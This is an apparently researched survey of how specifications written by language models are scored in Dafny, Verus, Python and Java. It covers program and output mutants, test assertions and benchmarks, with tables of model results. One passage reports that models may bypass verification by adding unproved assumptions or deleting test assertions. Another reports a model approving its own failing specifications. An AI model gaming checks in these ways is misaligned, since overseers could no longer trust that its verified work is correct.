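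For two equal points, the mutant returns 1, but Claude's third condition requires 0. A test with equal points would have killed the mutant, so the project's tests apparently don't include one. Whether a set counts as complete therefore depends on the test inputs as well as on the postconditions and the mutants. GPT-5's extra condition rewrites the whole function in one line, the kind of reimplementation that Endres and colleagues tried to discourage.

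In 16% of the cases, the set failed to constrain the state of an object. One set, for example, checked several fields of a new object but not `_points`, whose initial value the mutant had changed. In the remaining 6%, the postcondition crashed on the mutant's output, usually because it tried to read from `None`. The run then ended with −1, and the mutant survived. A check for `None` at the start of the condition would have killed the mutant.

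### Removing mutants

Zhang and Zhai recalculated the completeness score with some of the mutants removed, to see how much it depends on the choice of mutants. Removing mutants can raise the score but not lower it, because a set of postconditions then has fewer to kill. When they selected mutants at random, they averaged the scores over repeated draws.

| Mutants used | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
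|---|---|---|
| All | 0.255 | 0.207 |
| A random 80% | 0.262 | 0.212 |
| A random 20% | 0.307 | 0.261 |
| A random 10% | 0.331 | 0.298 |
| All except 5 random operators of the 11 | 0.265 | 0.215 |
| All except a random half of the model-written ones | 0.265 | 0.216 |
| Operator-based only | 0.309 | 0.294 |
| Model-written only | 0.277 | 0.229 |

Removing any single operator had little effect. The largest change was 0.004 in Python and 0.006 in Java, although 0.004 is about 7% of the very low Python average.

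A tenth of the mutant collection, only two or three mutants per method, exposes most of the incomplete sets. GPT-5 was correct in 48.3% of attempts. These few mutants lower its score to 33.1%, which is two thirds of the drop to 25.5% with the full collection. Most incomplete sets therefore have large gaps that almost any handful of mutants would reveal.

The score changes little when mutants are removed at random, so it does not depend on a few unusual mutants. Adding more mutants from the same two sources would probably lower it only slightly. Random removal does not test whether mutants from a different source would give a similar score, because a random sample contains the same kinds of mutant as the full collection.

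Removing a whole source of mutants is a better test of this, and it changes the scores much more. Without the model-written mutants, Claude's score rises by 42% and GPT-5's by 21%, and GPT-5's lead shrinks from 0.048 to 0.015. These scores imply that about 30% of the Claude sets that kill every operator-based mutant let a model-written one survive. A direct count elsewhere in the paper gives between 15% and 25%, depending on the language and prompt, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even by the direct count, the model-written mutants expose many gaps that the operator-based ones miss. A third source might expose more, especially since both existing sources make small changes to the reference implementation, an approach Endres and colleagues chose to avoid.

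### Reference postconditions and removed methods

Each method in the benchmark comes with a reference set of postconditions that is correct and kills every mutant. GPT-5-mini drafted these sets with access to a list of the mutants and their line-by-line differences from the original. Its drafts met this standard for 276 of the 420 methods. Two experts, who could also see the mutants, completed the other 144.

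The people who wrote the reference postconditions had therefore already seen what the postconditions would be checked against. This does not directly affect the models' scores, because scoring uses only the tests and the mutants. But the references show only that some set of postconditions can kill all the mutants, not that an expert who saw only the comment or the code would have written such a set. The paper reports no human score under those conditions to compare with GPT-5's.

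The removal of methods matters more for the scores. The benchmark excludes methods for which neither GPT-5-mini nor the experts could produce a complete set of postconditions. This removed 87 of 297 Python methods and 24 of 234 Java methods. Zhang and Zhai attribute 45 of the Python removals and 13 of the Java removals to limits of the notations. For example, a postcondition cannot inspect the items of a Python iterator without using them up. In other cases the check took too long to run, or the method, such as an 81-line recursive function, was too complicated for the experts.

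The published scores thus apply only to methods with a known complete answer. Counting every removed method as a failure for GPT-5 would lower its best completeness from 17% to 12% in Python and from 43% to 39% in Java. The selection may also favour GPT-5 slightly, because a method stayed in whenever the related GPT-5-mini could solve it. The authors maintain that their use of a language model introduces no bias towards particular models.

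Of more than 10,000 individual mutants, 45 were removed, 43 in Python and two in Java. Most of the 43 changed something that a postcondition cannot observe, such as a log message or the length of a pause. Two were equivalent mutants of a function that finds the points closest to a given location. They returned the right points in a different order, and a test that expected the original order had marked them as faulty.

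Such a mutant is noticed only if the postconditions fail to kill it. A reference set that wrongly required the original order would have killed both mutants and hidden the mistake. More equivalent mutants may therefore remain among the methods where GPT-5-mini's draft succeeded on the first try.

### Real bugs and shuffled outputs

Zhang and Zhai used mutants instead of real bugs because a repaired method usually has only one known faulty version, and rejecting that one version is weak evidence that a postcondition describes the method completely. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses real faulty versions, for 500 tasks from large Python projects. The model reads a report of the problem and the relevant code, then writes preconditions and postconditions for the functions involved. These must accept the repaired version on all the tests and reject the faulty version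 on every test that exposes the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 20.2% of the tasks and GPT-5 on 8.6%, even though the report describes what is going wrong.

Chen and colleagues also report completeness without requiring correctness, and GPT-5 scores 58.6% on that measure. But about 85% of the specifications counted in that 58.6% also reject correct behaviour.

In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) measure the rejection of wrong programs in only one experiment. Their system, also called Expecto, has GPT-4.1-mini write a specification from the top down, first outlining it and then defining each part, while an automatic solver checks the unfinished specification against a few examples. On EvalPlus and 127 harder exercises from the APPS collection, they use wrong outputs instead of wrong programs. They shuffle the right outputs among the inputs and choose five for each input. A specification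 passes if it accepts all the right outputs and rejects more than half of the shuffled ones. The threshold allows for shuffled outputs that happen to be right, such as one "YES" in place of another.

Expecto passed on 103 of the 164 EvalPlus exercises and 59 of the 127 APPS exercises. The better of the two prompts from Endres and colleagues passed on 86 and 24. Expecto stayed ahead when Lee and Heo varied the threshold from 0 to 100%. However, shuffled outputs are usually easy to reject. In the duplicate-removal exercise, the output for another list would often contain numbers that are missing from the input. Clause A, which requires every returned number to occur exactly once in the input, would reject those outputs, so it could pass even though it accepts the empty list for every input.

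Lee and Heo tested Expecto on 501 methods involved in 336 real bugs from Defects4J, using much the same rule for catching a bug as Endres and colleagues. Expecto caught the bug in 42 methods, compared with 6 and 14 for the two older prompts. For another 401 methods, its specification accepted the correct behaviour but did not catch the bug.

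## How is a Dafny postcondition scored when it cannot be run?

Researchers score a Python or Java postcondition by evaluating it on concrete values. Many Dafny postconditions can't be evaluated this way, so Lahiri uses the verifier instead. The verifier must first prove that the postcondition holds for a test's expected output. It then attempts the same proof for altered outputs, and the score is the fraction of these attempts that fail.

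### Postconditions that a computer cannot evaluate

Dafny's quantifiers, `forall` and `exists`, can range over infinitely many values. The dafny-lang community's manual gives the example `exists x: int :: x * x == 25`, meaning that some integer squared is 25. A program that tried the integers one by one would soon reach 5, but it would never finish if 25 were replaced with 26. According to the manual, Dafny can compile a search for a value if the programmer limits the range, for example to 0 ≤ x < 10.

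Making a postcondition complete can make it harder to run. In GPT-4's specification for the shared-elements task, clause 1 can be checked on the elements of the result alone, because the implication is trivially true for every other value. The repaired clause, with `<==>`, also constrains integers outside the result, so x ranges over all integers. A person can see that only the elements of the two arrays matter, but a compiler may not. In an answer to a user's question, Dafny's developers discuss the set of all positive integers that belong to a given finite set. Dafny accepts the definition when it includes the membership test directly, but rejects it when the test is in a separate predicate, because it no longer finds a bound.

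Ghost variables cause a different problem because they exist only for the proof, and the compiler removes them along with the specification. For example, a ghost variable might count the comparisons that a sorting method makes, so that the postcondition can limit their number. The compiled program has no such count to check. Some Dafny postconditions do have an executable form, and the later section "What happens when the score is used to select or train a model's specifications?" covers SpecRL, which uses compiled checks.

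### Proving the expected output

Each of Lahiri's tests consists of an input i and an expected output o. A postcondition φ is correct on a set of tests T if the following Hoare triple holds for every test in T:

{true} x := i; y := o; {φ(x, y)}

Here x stands for the method's inputs and y for its outputs. The program between the conditions only assigns the test's values to x and y and does not include the method's own code, so the triple holds exactly when φ(i, o) is true. The check needs no loop invariant because this program has no loop. It also needs no reference implementation because the test already contains the expected output.

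To express the triple in Dafny, Lahiri keeps the method's header and postcondition and replaces its body. For the first shared-elements test, the new body is as follows (shortened, comments added):

```
{
  var a1 := new int[] [3, 4, 5, 6];
  var a2 := new int[] [5, 7, 4, 10];
  // x := i
  assume {:axiom} a[..a.Length] == a1[..a1.Length];
  assume {:axiom} b[..b.Length] == a2[..a2.Length];
  // y := o
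  result := [4, 5];
}
```

A Dafny method cannot assign new values to its own inputs. The code therefore creates two arrays with the test's values and makes the verifier assume that the inputs `a` and `b` have the same contents as those arrays.

The full version also asserts that the arrays agree at each position. These assertions add no information, but the proof needs them. To show that 4 occurs in `a`, the prover must find a position where `a` contains 4, and it tries only values suggested by expressions it has already encountered. An assertion that mentions `a[1]` supplies that position.

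### Altering the output

The vacuous postcondition `ensures true` passes the correctness check, so Lahiri repeats the check with output mutants. For an altered output o′, the triple is

{true} x := i; y := o′; {φ(x, y)}

and this time the proof should fail. If it fails, the mutant counts as killed. If it succeeds, the postcondition accepts the altered output and the mutant survives. Let T₁ be the set of all pairs (i, o′) and T₂ the subset for which the triple does not hold. The completeness score is

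score = |T₂| / |T₁|

Every altered output counts separately, whereas a single violation on any test is enough to kill a program mutant.

Lahiri makes up to five different mutants per test, with a simple rule for each type of output.

| Type of output | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | flip the value | `true` becomes `false` |
| Integer | add or subtract a random number from 1 to 10 | 8 becomes 13 |
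| String | replace a character with a random one, or append one | "cat" becomes "cot" or "cats" |
| Array or sequence of integers | drop an element, or insert a random value at a random position | [4, 5] becomes [4] or [4, 9, 5] |

If each mutant differs from [4, 5] by one such change, dropping an element gives [4] or [5], and both satisfy the two clauses of GPT-4's postcondition. An inserted value is either not a shared element, which violates clause 1, or a second 4 or 5, which violates clause 2, so the postcondition kills every insertion. With five mutants that include both deletions, the score is 3/5, or 0.6, which is the score Lahiri reports. The repaired postcondition kills all five.

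The expected results of the other two tests, [3, 4] and [13, 14], also have two elements. Five different mutants can include at most two deletions, so GPT-4's postcondition can't score below 0.6 on these tests. If a test had ten shared elements, all five mutants might be deletions, and the same flaw would reduce the score to 0.

### When a failed proof only means "unknown"

Lahiri himself raises the objection that the prover may have failed to prove a true statement. In that case the postcondition accepts the altered output, but the mutant still counts as killed and the score is too high. Such failures can't make the score too low, because a mutant survives only if the verifier has proved the postcondition for it.

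Lahiri replies that he calculates completeness only after the verifier has proved the postcondition for the expected output of every test. The proofs for o and o′ differ in one concrete value, and he conjectures that they usually need almost the same reasoning, including the same values for the quantified variables. If so, when the proof for o succeeds and the proof for o′ fails, the statement about o′ is very probably false.

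Recursive definitions are a good test of this conjecture because proofs about them may need many steps. One MBPP task is to count the true values in a Boolean array, and its specification defines the count of an array using the count of its tail. Dafny's FAQ page *How do I format a string?* explains that the verifier normally expands a recursive definition only once or twice. This is usually enough for a general proof by induction, and more expansions can slow the verifier down. But counting the true values in a particular six-element array takes about six expansions. The programmer can raise the limit with the `fuel` attribute.

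The conjecture is convincing on this task. With the default limit, the proof for the right count fails, so the specification gets no completeness score rather than a false one. With a high enough limit, the prover can calculate the count. If the count is 4, the prover can reject 5 as easily as it confirms 4, because both proofs involve the same array and the same number of expansions.

It is less convincing when the number of expansions depends on the output. Suppose a method returns n, the number of elements that must be read from the left of an array to reach the first even number. Its postcondition requires only that the first n elements contain an even number, so it also accepts values of n that are too large. A recursive predicate checks this by searching those n elements from last to first. For [2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the right answer is 1, and a single expansion proves that it satisfies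 the postcondition. The mutant output 5 satisfies it too, but the proof needs five expansions. By default, Dafny stops before that, so the mutant counts as killed although the postcondition accepts it.

Lahiri does not measure how often such false kills occur. A stricter method would also have the verifier try to prove that φ(i, o′) is false, and exclude any mutant for which neither proof succeeds.

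### The trial on MBPP-DFY

Lahiri tried the method on MBPP-DFY, Misu and colleagues' Dafny version of MBPP. It has 153 tasks with specifications, some written by people, and three tests per task. He could check 64 of the specifications.

Many of the remaining 89 failed because his script could not read parts of the Dafny files, such as two-dimensional arrays. Others were too hard for the prover because of recursive definitions or quantifiers. To prove that 97 is prime, for instance, the prover has to consider every number up to 96. The 64 are therefore probably easier than average, and the results may not carry over to more complicated postconditions.

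Among the specifications he could check, those that humans had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it, with a few exceptions. The correctness check also caught a wrong specification for the duplicate-removal task, where GPT-4 had assumed that one copy of each number should stay.

The score is only a rough measure of strength. One of the weak specifications is for a task that counts the substrings whose digits add up to their length, and its postcondition requires only that the count is not negative. Suppose the right count is 3. The rule for integers allows 20 different mutants, from −7 to 13 without the 3, and 7 of them are negative, so the postcondition would score 0.35 on average. If the right count were above 10, no mutant would be negative and the postcondition would score 0.

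At least three specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak. The one for the shared elements and the one for removing the elements of one array from another had the same flaw and needed the same repair. The third, for the largest difference between any two elements of a list, only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so any larger number also satisfied it. Under the rule for integers, it kills the mutants made by subtracting and accepts those made by adding, so it scores about 0.5 on average. All three had passed a manual review, so a mechanical check is useful even for short specifications by careful authors.

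For three other tasks with specifications labelled strong, the correctness check failed because Misu and colleagues had made mistakes in copying the tests from Python. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, and another had 31 instead of 32. A failed correctness check can therefore mean that the postcondition is wrong, the test is wrong, or the prover was not strong enough, and someone has to find out which.

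### Ruling out every other output at once

Five altered outputs are a small sample of the possible wrong ones. The system described in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) therefore searches for wrong outputs that the postcondition accepts. It tries random outputs first and then slightly changed versions of the expected output, since accepted wrong outputs often resemble the right one.

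But verifiers can prove claims about infinitely many values. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, use this to avoid mutants altogether. They write an ordinary test that calls the method on a fixed input and asserts what the result should be, but they have Dafny prove the assertion instead of running it. For the shared-elements task, such a test could look like this:

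```
method TestSharedElements() {
  var a := new int[] [3, 4, 5, 6];
  var b := new int[] [5, 7, 4, 10];
  var r := SharedElements(a, b);
  assert r == [4, 5] || r == [5, 4];
}
```

Like Verus, Dafny uses only a method's specification when it checks a call, so it can rely only on what the postcondition guarantees about `r`. It can prove the assertion only if the postcondition rules out every result except [4, 5] and [5, 4]. GPT-4's version also allows [4], [5] and the empty list, so the proof fails. The repaired version logically implies the assertion, although Dafny may need help to prove it.

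In general, for a precondition P, an input i and the valid outputs o₁ to oₚ, the test passes if the verifier can prove

P(i) ∧ ∀y (φ(i, y) ⇒ y = o₁ ∨ … ∨ y = oₚ)

In the notation of the first section, this means A lies inside V for input i. Every output mutant of that test would then be killed, so there is no reason to create any.

This is close to the check that Lahiri rejected because it gives only a yes or a no and fails when a task has several valid outputs. Listing the alternatives in the assertion solves the second problem if whoever writes the test knows all the valid outputs (see "Which wrong behaviours should a postcondition have to reject?"). The result is still only a yes or a no, so GPT-4's postcondition and `ensures true` both fail the test above, although GPT-4's rules out far more.

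Test assertions have an advantage over output mutants when the prover fails to complete a proof. A failed proof raises the score with output mutants, but it counts against the postcondition with test assertions. With test assertions, a weak prover may therefore cause a good postcondition to be rejected, but it can't make an incomplete one pass.

However, the assertions cannot establish that a postcondition is correct, because `ensures false`, which accepts nothing, implies any assertion about the result. Faria and colleagues therefore also require Dafny to prove that the program meets the postcondition. This rules out `ensures false`, but it makes the program the standard of correctness, which can be a problem when the task allows results that the program never produces.

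### Three postconditions for one search

One example shows both kinds of mistake. A method searches an array for a value x and, according to its comment, returns an index where x occurs, or −1 if there is none. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three postconditions for it in separate attempts, and the program verified against all three.

The first postcondition requires x to be absent if the result is −1 and to be at the returned index if the result is 0 or more. It does not restrict results below −1, so it accepts −2 for every array, and no test assertion passes. The second adds that the result is at least −1 and less than the length of the array. It is correct and passes every test.

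Output mutants would probably have exposed the weakness of the first postcondition as well. In one test, the method searches [3, 2, 1, 3] for 2, and the right answer is 1. Of the 20 mutants that Lahiri's rule for integers allows, the postcondition accepts the eight from −9 to −2. The chance that five different mutants include none of these eight is about 5%, whereas the assertion involves no random choice.

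The third postcondition adds that x does not occur before the returned index. The program returns the first occurrence, but the comment does not require this. If the array is [3, 2, 1, 3] and x is 3, the valid answers are 0 and 3. The third postcondition allows only 0, and the test still passes because 0 is one of the listed alternatives.

To catch such cases, Faria and colleagues add negative tests, which are statements that Dafny should fail to prove. Here the negative test asserts that the result is 0. The proof fails with the correct postcondition, because the result might be 3, but succeeds with the third postcondition, which shows that the third is too strong.

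### Results on 110 programs

The experiment used 110 Dafny programs, of which 85 were revised from MBPP-DFY, 15 came from the researchers' earlier work and 10 were new. The researchers removed every specification, loop invariant and other proof annotation, and left the code, comments and test assertions. A language model had to restore what was missing. If verification failed, the model got the error messages and tried again, up to ten attempts in total.

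| Models, with error messages | Verified after 5 attempts | Verified after 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in parallel | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning effort | 75.5% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 34.5% |

Running in parallel, the two models solved 108 programs, with two attempts on average. Without error messages, five independent attempts solved only 57.3%. The experts' solutions to the two unsolved programs, for fast modular exponentiation and prime factorisation, needed 4 and 10 auxiliary theorems.

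A verified program may still have a weak specification, so the researchers compared all 110 generated specifications with the experts' by hand. They judged 106 to be logically equivalent. Of the other four, three had a precondition that allowed more inputs than the comment did, and one had a postcondition that was too strong. None of the 110 had a weak postcondition. The specifications for the shared elements and for removing one array's elements from another had been too weak in MBPP-DFY, but the generated versions did not have those gaps. All four exceptions had passed the original tests, but negative tests exposed them, and Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected each one.

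This is a much better result than GPT-4's on similar tasks, but it is hard to say how much is due to the test assertions. The researchers examined 165 of Claude's failed attempts, leaving out syntax errors and timeouts. Only seven had a program that verified but failed the tests because of a weak or missing postcondition. Those seven would have passed without the assertions. Newer models may also write weak postconditions less often.

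The models also saw the tests while they wrote the specifications, which Endres and colleagues did not allow. A postcondition that only listed the test inputs with their expected results would satisfy every assertion, and the program would verify against it. The researchers found no such postconditions when they compared the specifications with the experts', but this check is impossible without expert specifications. Many of the experts' solutions had been public for some time, but the researchers found no sign of copying. A program's origin had no significant effect on success (p = 0.67) after they accounted for its size and the annotations it needed.

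The method's main drawback is the extra proof work. The prover needed hints for 56% of the programs, especially in the tests. For example, to prove that a primality check returns `false` for 10, Dafny needs an assertion that 10 is divisible by 2. In a statistical model of all the results, each additional hint in the expert solution multiplied the odds of success by about 0.56, compared with 0.93 for each additional line of code. The extra proof work may also lead language models to bypass verification, for example by adding unproved assumptions or deleting test assertions. The prompt forbids both, but Faria and colleagues still recommend that a person inspect the result.

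An assertion can catch errors that a set of mutants misses. One MBPP task is to select the odd numbers from a list. Faria and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues' extension of Lahiri's method accepted a postcondition for this task that does not require the numbers to keep their original order. Lahiri's own rule for lists would miss this error too, because it drops or inserts one element, which never merely reorders the list. An assertion that the result equals [1, 3, 5] fails because the postcondition also allows [3, 1, 5]. This works even if nobody anticipated reordering as a mistake.

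## How are language-model-written Verus specifications scored?

Researchers score a Verus specification on concrete cases, testing the precondition with valid and invalid inputs and the postcondition with right and wrong outputs. In Lahiri's trial with Dafny, a mutant counted as killed whenever the prover failed to show that the postcondition accepts it. Two studies of Verus are stricter and count a rejection only if the verifier proves it or a compiled version of the specification returns `false`.

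In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications for programming-contest problems, and the best model passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,081 specifications that Verus had already accepted together with a program and a proof, and only 42.3% passed all the further checks.

### Compiling a specification into Rust

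Verus leaves specifications out of the compiled program, so a test cannot call them. Verus therefore offers the `exec_spec!` macro, which generates an executable version of a specification function.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate their method with a small task: find the first position of a number k in a sorted array, or return −1 if k is absent. One of their incomplete postconditions for it amounts to the following (rewritten in a shorter form, without type conversions):

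```
spec fn post_spec(s: In1, r: Out) -> bool {
  // Not found: k is nowhere in the array
  (r.pos == -1
    && (forall |i: usize| 0 <= i < s.n
          ==> s.arr[i] != s.k))
  // Found: k is at the returned position
  || (0 <= r.pos < s.n && s.arr[r.pos] == s.k)
}
```

Positions start at zero, so for the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, the right answer is 1. The postcondition also accepts 2 and 3 because it doesn't require the first occurrence.

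The macro turns the `forall` into a loop that tries each i from 0 to n − 1 and returns `false` at the first counterexample. This works only because i has a finite range. The Verus guide's page *Producing executable code from spec functions with the exec_spec! macro* describes the original macro as supporting quantifiers over one variable between two limits and excluding `int` and `nat`, Verus's types for integers of any size. For the contest problems, Agarwal and colleagues added quantifiers over several variables, as well as sets, maps and other collections.

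The original macro also proves that the compiled function agrees with the specification. This proof can fail even when the compiled function would work on a test, so the researchers added a version that skips the proof. Verus' documentation for *exec_spec_unverified* warns that users then have to trust the translation. If the compiled arithmetic overflows, the run stops with an error and returns no verdict.

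For each test case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the case, and also that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles and runs the specification. Many tests of the stronger models' postconditions needed this last step, whereas preconditions were more often simple enough for a proof. If the run exceeds its time or memory limit, the case remains undecided and the specification doesn't pass.

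### Separate tests for preconditions and postconditions

The Verus-SpecBench benchmark has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model fills in two functions, `pre_spec` for the precondition and `post_spec` for the postcondition. Each task has four kinds of test, shown here for the search example.

| Kind of test | Example | Required verdict | Average number per task |
|---|---|---|---|
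| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | `pre_spec` accepts | 80 |
| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3], k = 2 (not sorted) | `pre_spec` rejects | 21 |
| Right output | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24, result −1 | `post_spec` accepts | 78 |
| Wrong output | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, result 3 | `post_spec` rejects | 55 |

A specification solves the task only if it passes every test of all four kinds. Tests with right outputs check whether a postcondition is correct, and tests with wrong outputs check whether it is complete.

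The model works as an agent that can edit files, run commands and call Verus. It receives the problem text, a worked example for another problem, the Verus documentation and the evaluator's code. It also receives three sample tests, each a valid input or a correct output. A specification that returned `true` for everything would pass these three, so the agent has to work out from the problem text what to exclude. It can spend at most $2.50 and 75 minutes on each task.

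### Wrong outputs from contest hacks

The wrong outputs come from programs that people wrote for contests. On Codeforces, after a program passes the official tests, another competitor may try to "hack" it by submitting an input on which it fails. If the site rejects the input as invalid, the benchmark uses it as an invalid-input test, unless the text is malformed. If the input is valid, the site runs the program and a checker determines whether its output is correct. The benchmark then uses the input and output as a right-output or wrong-output test, depending on the verdict.

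Like the natural mutants of Endres and colleagues, these programs are serious attempts at the problem. But the benchmark keeps only single input-output pairs, and a postcondition has to reject every wrong pair. The Codeforces checker also recognises different right answers to the same input, which 92 of the tasks allow.

One problem asks for the whole numbers from l to r to be split into pairs whose members have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even. For the numbers from 3 to 6, a hacked program returned the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6). The postcondition accepts this output because each pair contains an odd number, although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

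In another problem, the program must choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a function that compares two rectangles by this ratio, but its postcondition never calls the function. The postcondition therefore accepts a 9 × 15 rectangle with a ratio of about 17.1, although the sticks allow a 1 × 1 square with a ratio of 16.

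### Results for six models

| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and right outputs | Passes all tests | Average share of wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 28.8% |

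If the specifications had not been tested on invalid inputs and wrong outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have come close to Gemini. About a quarter of its specifications that accepted all valid inputs and correct outputs also accepted at least one invalid input or wrong output, compared with 6% for Gemini. Some of these specifications failed because their preconditions were too weak. For example, one problem guarantees that all but at most one of the given rectangles share a point, and both models' preconditions omit this guarantee, which a program's proof may depend on.

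The shares in the last column are hard to read as a measure of completeness, because a specification that doesn't compile gets no credit for rejecting anything. Compilation errors account for 54 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failures, and they are the main cause of failure in several kinds of test for the three open models (the last three in the table). The limits of `exec_spec` explain only some of these errors, since for at least 86% of the tasks at least one model wrote a specification that compiled and passed every test.

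Specifications can also be too strict. In a problem about counting the points with integer coordinates inside a set of circles, Gemini's postcondition recalculates the answer by sorting and merging intervals. This calculation contains a mistake, so the postcondition rejects the right answer, 13, for a case with only two circles. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all tests on this problem with a simpler calculation that counts the points column by column.

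Most of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures do not come from misunderstanding the problem. Of the 187 tasks where its specification had failed and the researchers could test its Python program, it solved 153 in Python. It solved between 55.9% and 57.8% of the tasks in each of three runs, but the tasks it solved varied, with 34.8% solved in all three runs and 75.6% in at least one. When the model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

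### How often accepted specifications fail further checks

Verus-SpecBench doesn't require anyone to write a program that meets the specification. Wang and colleagues instead study complete files, each containing a program, a generated specification and a proof. Their 762 tasks come from five collections: 450 from VeriCoding, 144 from VerusBench, and 168 from Verus versions of MBPP, HumanEval and a set of Dafny programs. Four generation systems and five models produced 13,716 files, and Verus accepted about half.

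Their example of an accepted but weak specification is for a program that returns a shortest list from a collection of lists. The postcondition requires the result to have the minimum length but doesn't require it to come from the collection, so it accepts [9] for the collection {[1, 2], [3]}.

Each accepted file goes through three further checks:

- The triviality check asks Verus to prove that the precondition is always false or the postcondition always true.
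- The test suite contains right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs, on average about six, five and four per task. A language model and simple alteration rules propose the cases. The reference program supplies the right outputs, and Verus confirms that the reference postcondition rejects the wrong ones.
- The comparison asks Verus to prove that the generated precondition and postcondition are logically equivalent to those of a reference specification.

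The table gives the results for the 7,081 accepted specifications. The same specification can fail several checks.

| Result | Specifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three checks | 2,995 | 42.3% |
| Failed at least one check | 3,790 | 53.5% |
| No failure, but at least one check unfinished | 296 | 4.2% |
| Failed the triviality check | 104 | 1.5% |
| Failed the test suite | 1,672 | 23.6% |
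| Failed the comparison | 3,765 | 53.2% |

A failed comparison only means that Verus did not find a proof of equivalence, so the study did not establish that all 53.5% differ from the references. Of the specifications that failed a check, 44.7% had either a concrete counterexample or a proof of triviality, and these make up about 24% of all accepted specifications. The true share that differs from the references is probably between 24% and 58%, the share that did not pass every check.

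Passing the tests was weak evidence that a specification was equivalent to the reference. Verus could prove equivalence for only 63.2% of the 4,749 specifications that passed every available test. Every model wrote some specifications that passed the tests but that Verus could not prove equivalent. The next table shows the results for one generation system, StarVerus, with worked examples in the prompt.

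| Model | Accepted by Verus, out of 762 | Passed all available tests | Proved equivalent, of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 672 | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 610 | 70.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 590 | 71.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 558 | 69.0% | 62.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 487 | 70.4% | 67.3% |

Verus accepted 62 more specifications from DeepSeek-Reasoner than from DeepSeek-Chat. But multiplying across the rows gives about 276 and 277 specifications that also passed the tests and matched the reference, so the additional accepted specifications did not increase this number. These models are older than the strongest ones in Verus-SpecBench, and the percentages may be higher for newer models.

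### When the precondition excludes the test input

A faulty precondition can make a good postcondition look weak. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q accepts an input-output pair if P implies Q for that pair. This matches the Hoare triple, which places no requirement on outputs for inputs outside the precondition. So if P is false for a test input, the specification accepts every output for it, including wrong ones.

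The function from the first section that multiplies x by eight shows the effect. The user wants it to work for −16 ≤ x < 16. Suppose a model writes the right postcondition, that the result equals 8x, but a precondition that is too narrow, 0 ≤ x < 16. The table shows four cases under three rules.

| Case | "If P, then Q" | Tests by Wang and colleagues | `post_spec` alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5, result 40 (right) | accepts | passes | accepts |
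| x = 5, result 41 (wrong) | rejects | passes | rejects |
| x = −3, result −24 (right) | accepts | fails | accepts |
| x = −3, result 24 (wrong) | accepts | fails | rejects |

Under the rule "if P, then Q", the specification rejects one of the two wrong outputs, so its completeness score is 0.5 even though the postcondition is exact. Leaving out the inputs that P excludes would raise the score to 1, but then no test would check the postcondition on negative numbers. Under either rule, a postcondition that required nothing for negative x would get the same score as the exact one.

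In their actual tests, Wang and colleagues require P to be true for every valid input. A right pair passes if P and Q are both true, and a wrong pair passes if P is true and Q is false. A specification therefore can't score well by excluding difficult inputs, because the right pair at x = −3 fails if P excludes that input. But the wrong pair fails too, which makes the postcondition look incomplete. When the researchers made 394 preconditions stricter and left the postconditions alone, the tests with wrong outputs failed for 355 of the specifications.

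Agarwal and colleagues evaluate `post_spec` on its own, so in this example it gets full marks and only the valid-input test for x = −3 fails, which points to the precondition. However, a model may call `pre_spec` inside `post_spec`, as GPT-5.3-Codex did in the pairing problem. With the precondition above, `post_spec` would then return `false` for every output at x = −3. It would get credit for rejecting the wrong output, 24, but would fail the test for the correct output, −24.

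If the precondition is `false`, the specification accepts every output for every input, and any program verifies against it. The triviality check detects this case, which almost never occurred among the accepted specifications. About 1.4% of those specifications had a postcondition that was always true. The check doesn't detect preconditions that exclude only some valid inputs.

Preconditions can also distort the comparison with the reference, because Verus compares the two postconditions without assuming either precondition. One generated specification for finding the smallest element of an array failed only because its postcondition differs from the reference for empty arrays, which have no smallest element and are excluded by the task.

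### Which faults the tests detect

The two papers use "soundness" and "completeness" in the same way for postconditions but in opposite ways for preconditions. Wang and colleagues call a specification sound if it requires at least as much of the program as the reference does, and a specification that covers more inputs requires more.

| Property | Agarwal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Term used here |
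|---|---|---|---|
| The postcondition accepts right outputs | completeness | completeness | correctness |
| The postcondition rejects wrong outputs | soundness | soundness | completeness |
| The precondition accepts valid inputs | completeness | soundness | (none) |
| The precondition rejects invalid inputs | soundness | completeness | (none) |

To measure what their tests can detect, Wang and colleagues took specifications that had passed all the tests and matched the reference. They changed one condition at a time and kept 943 versions that Verus still accepted and that provably differed from the original.

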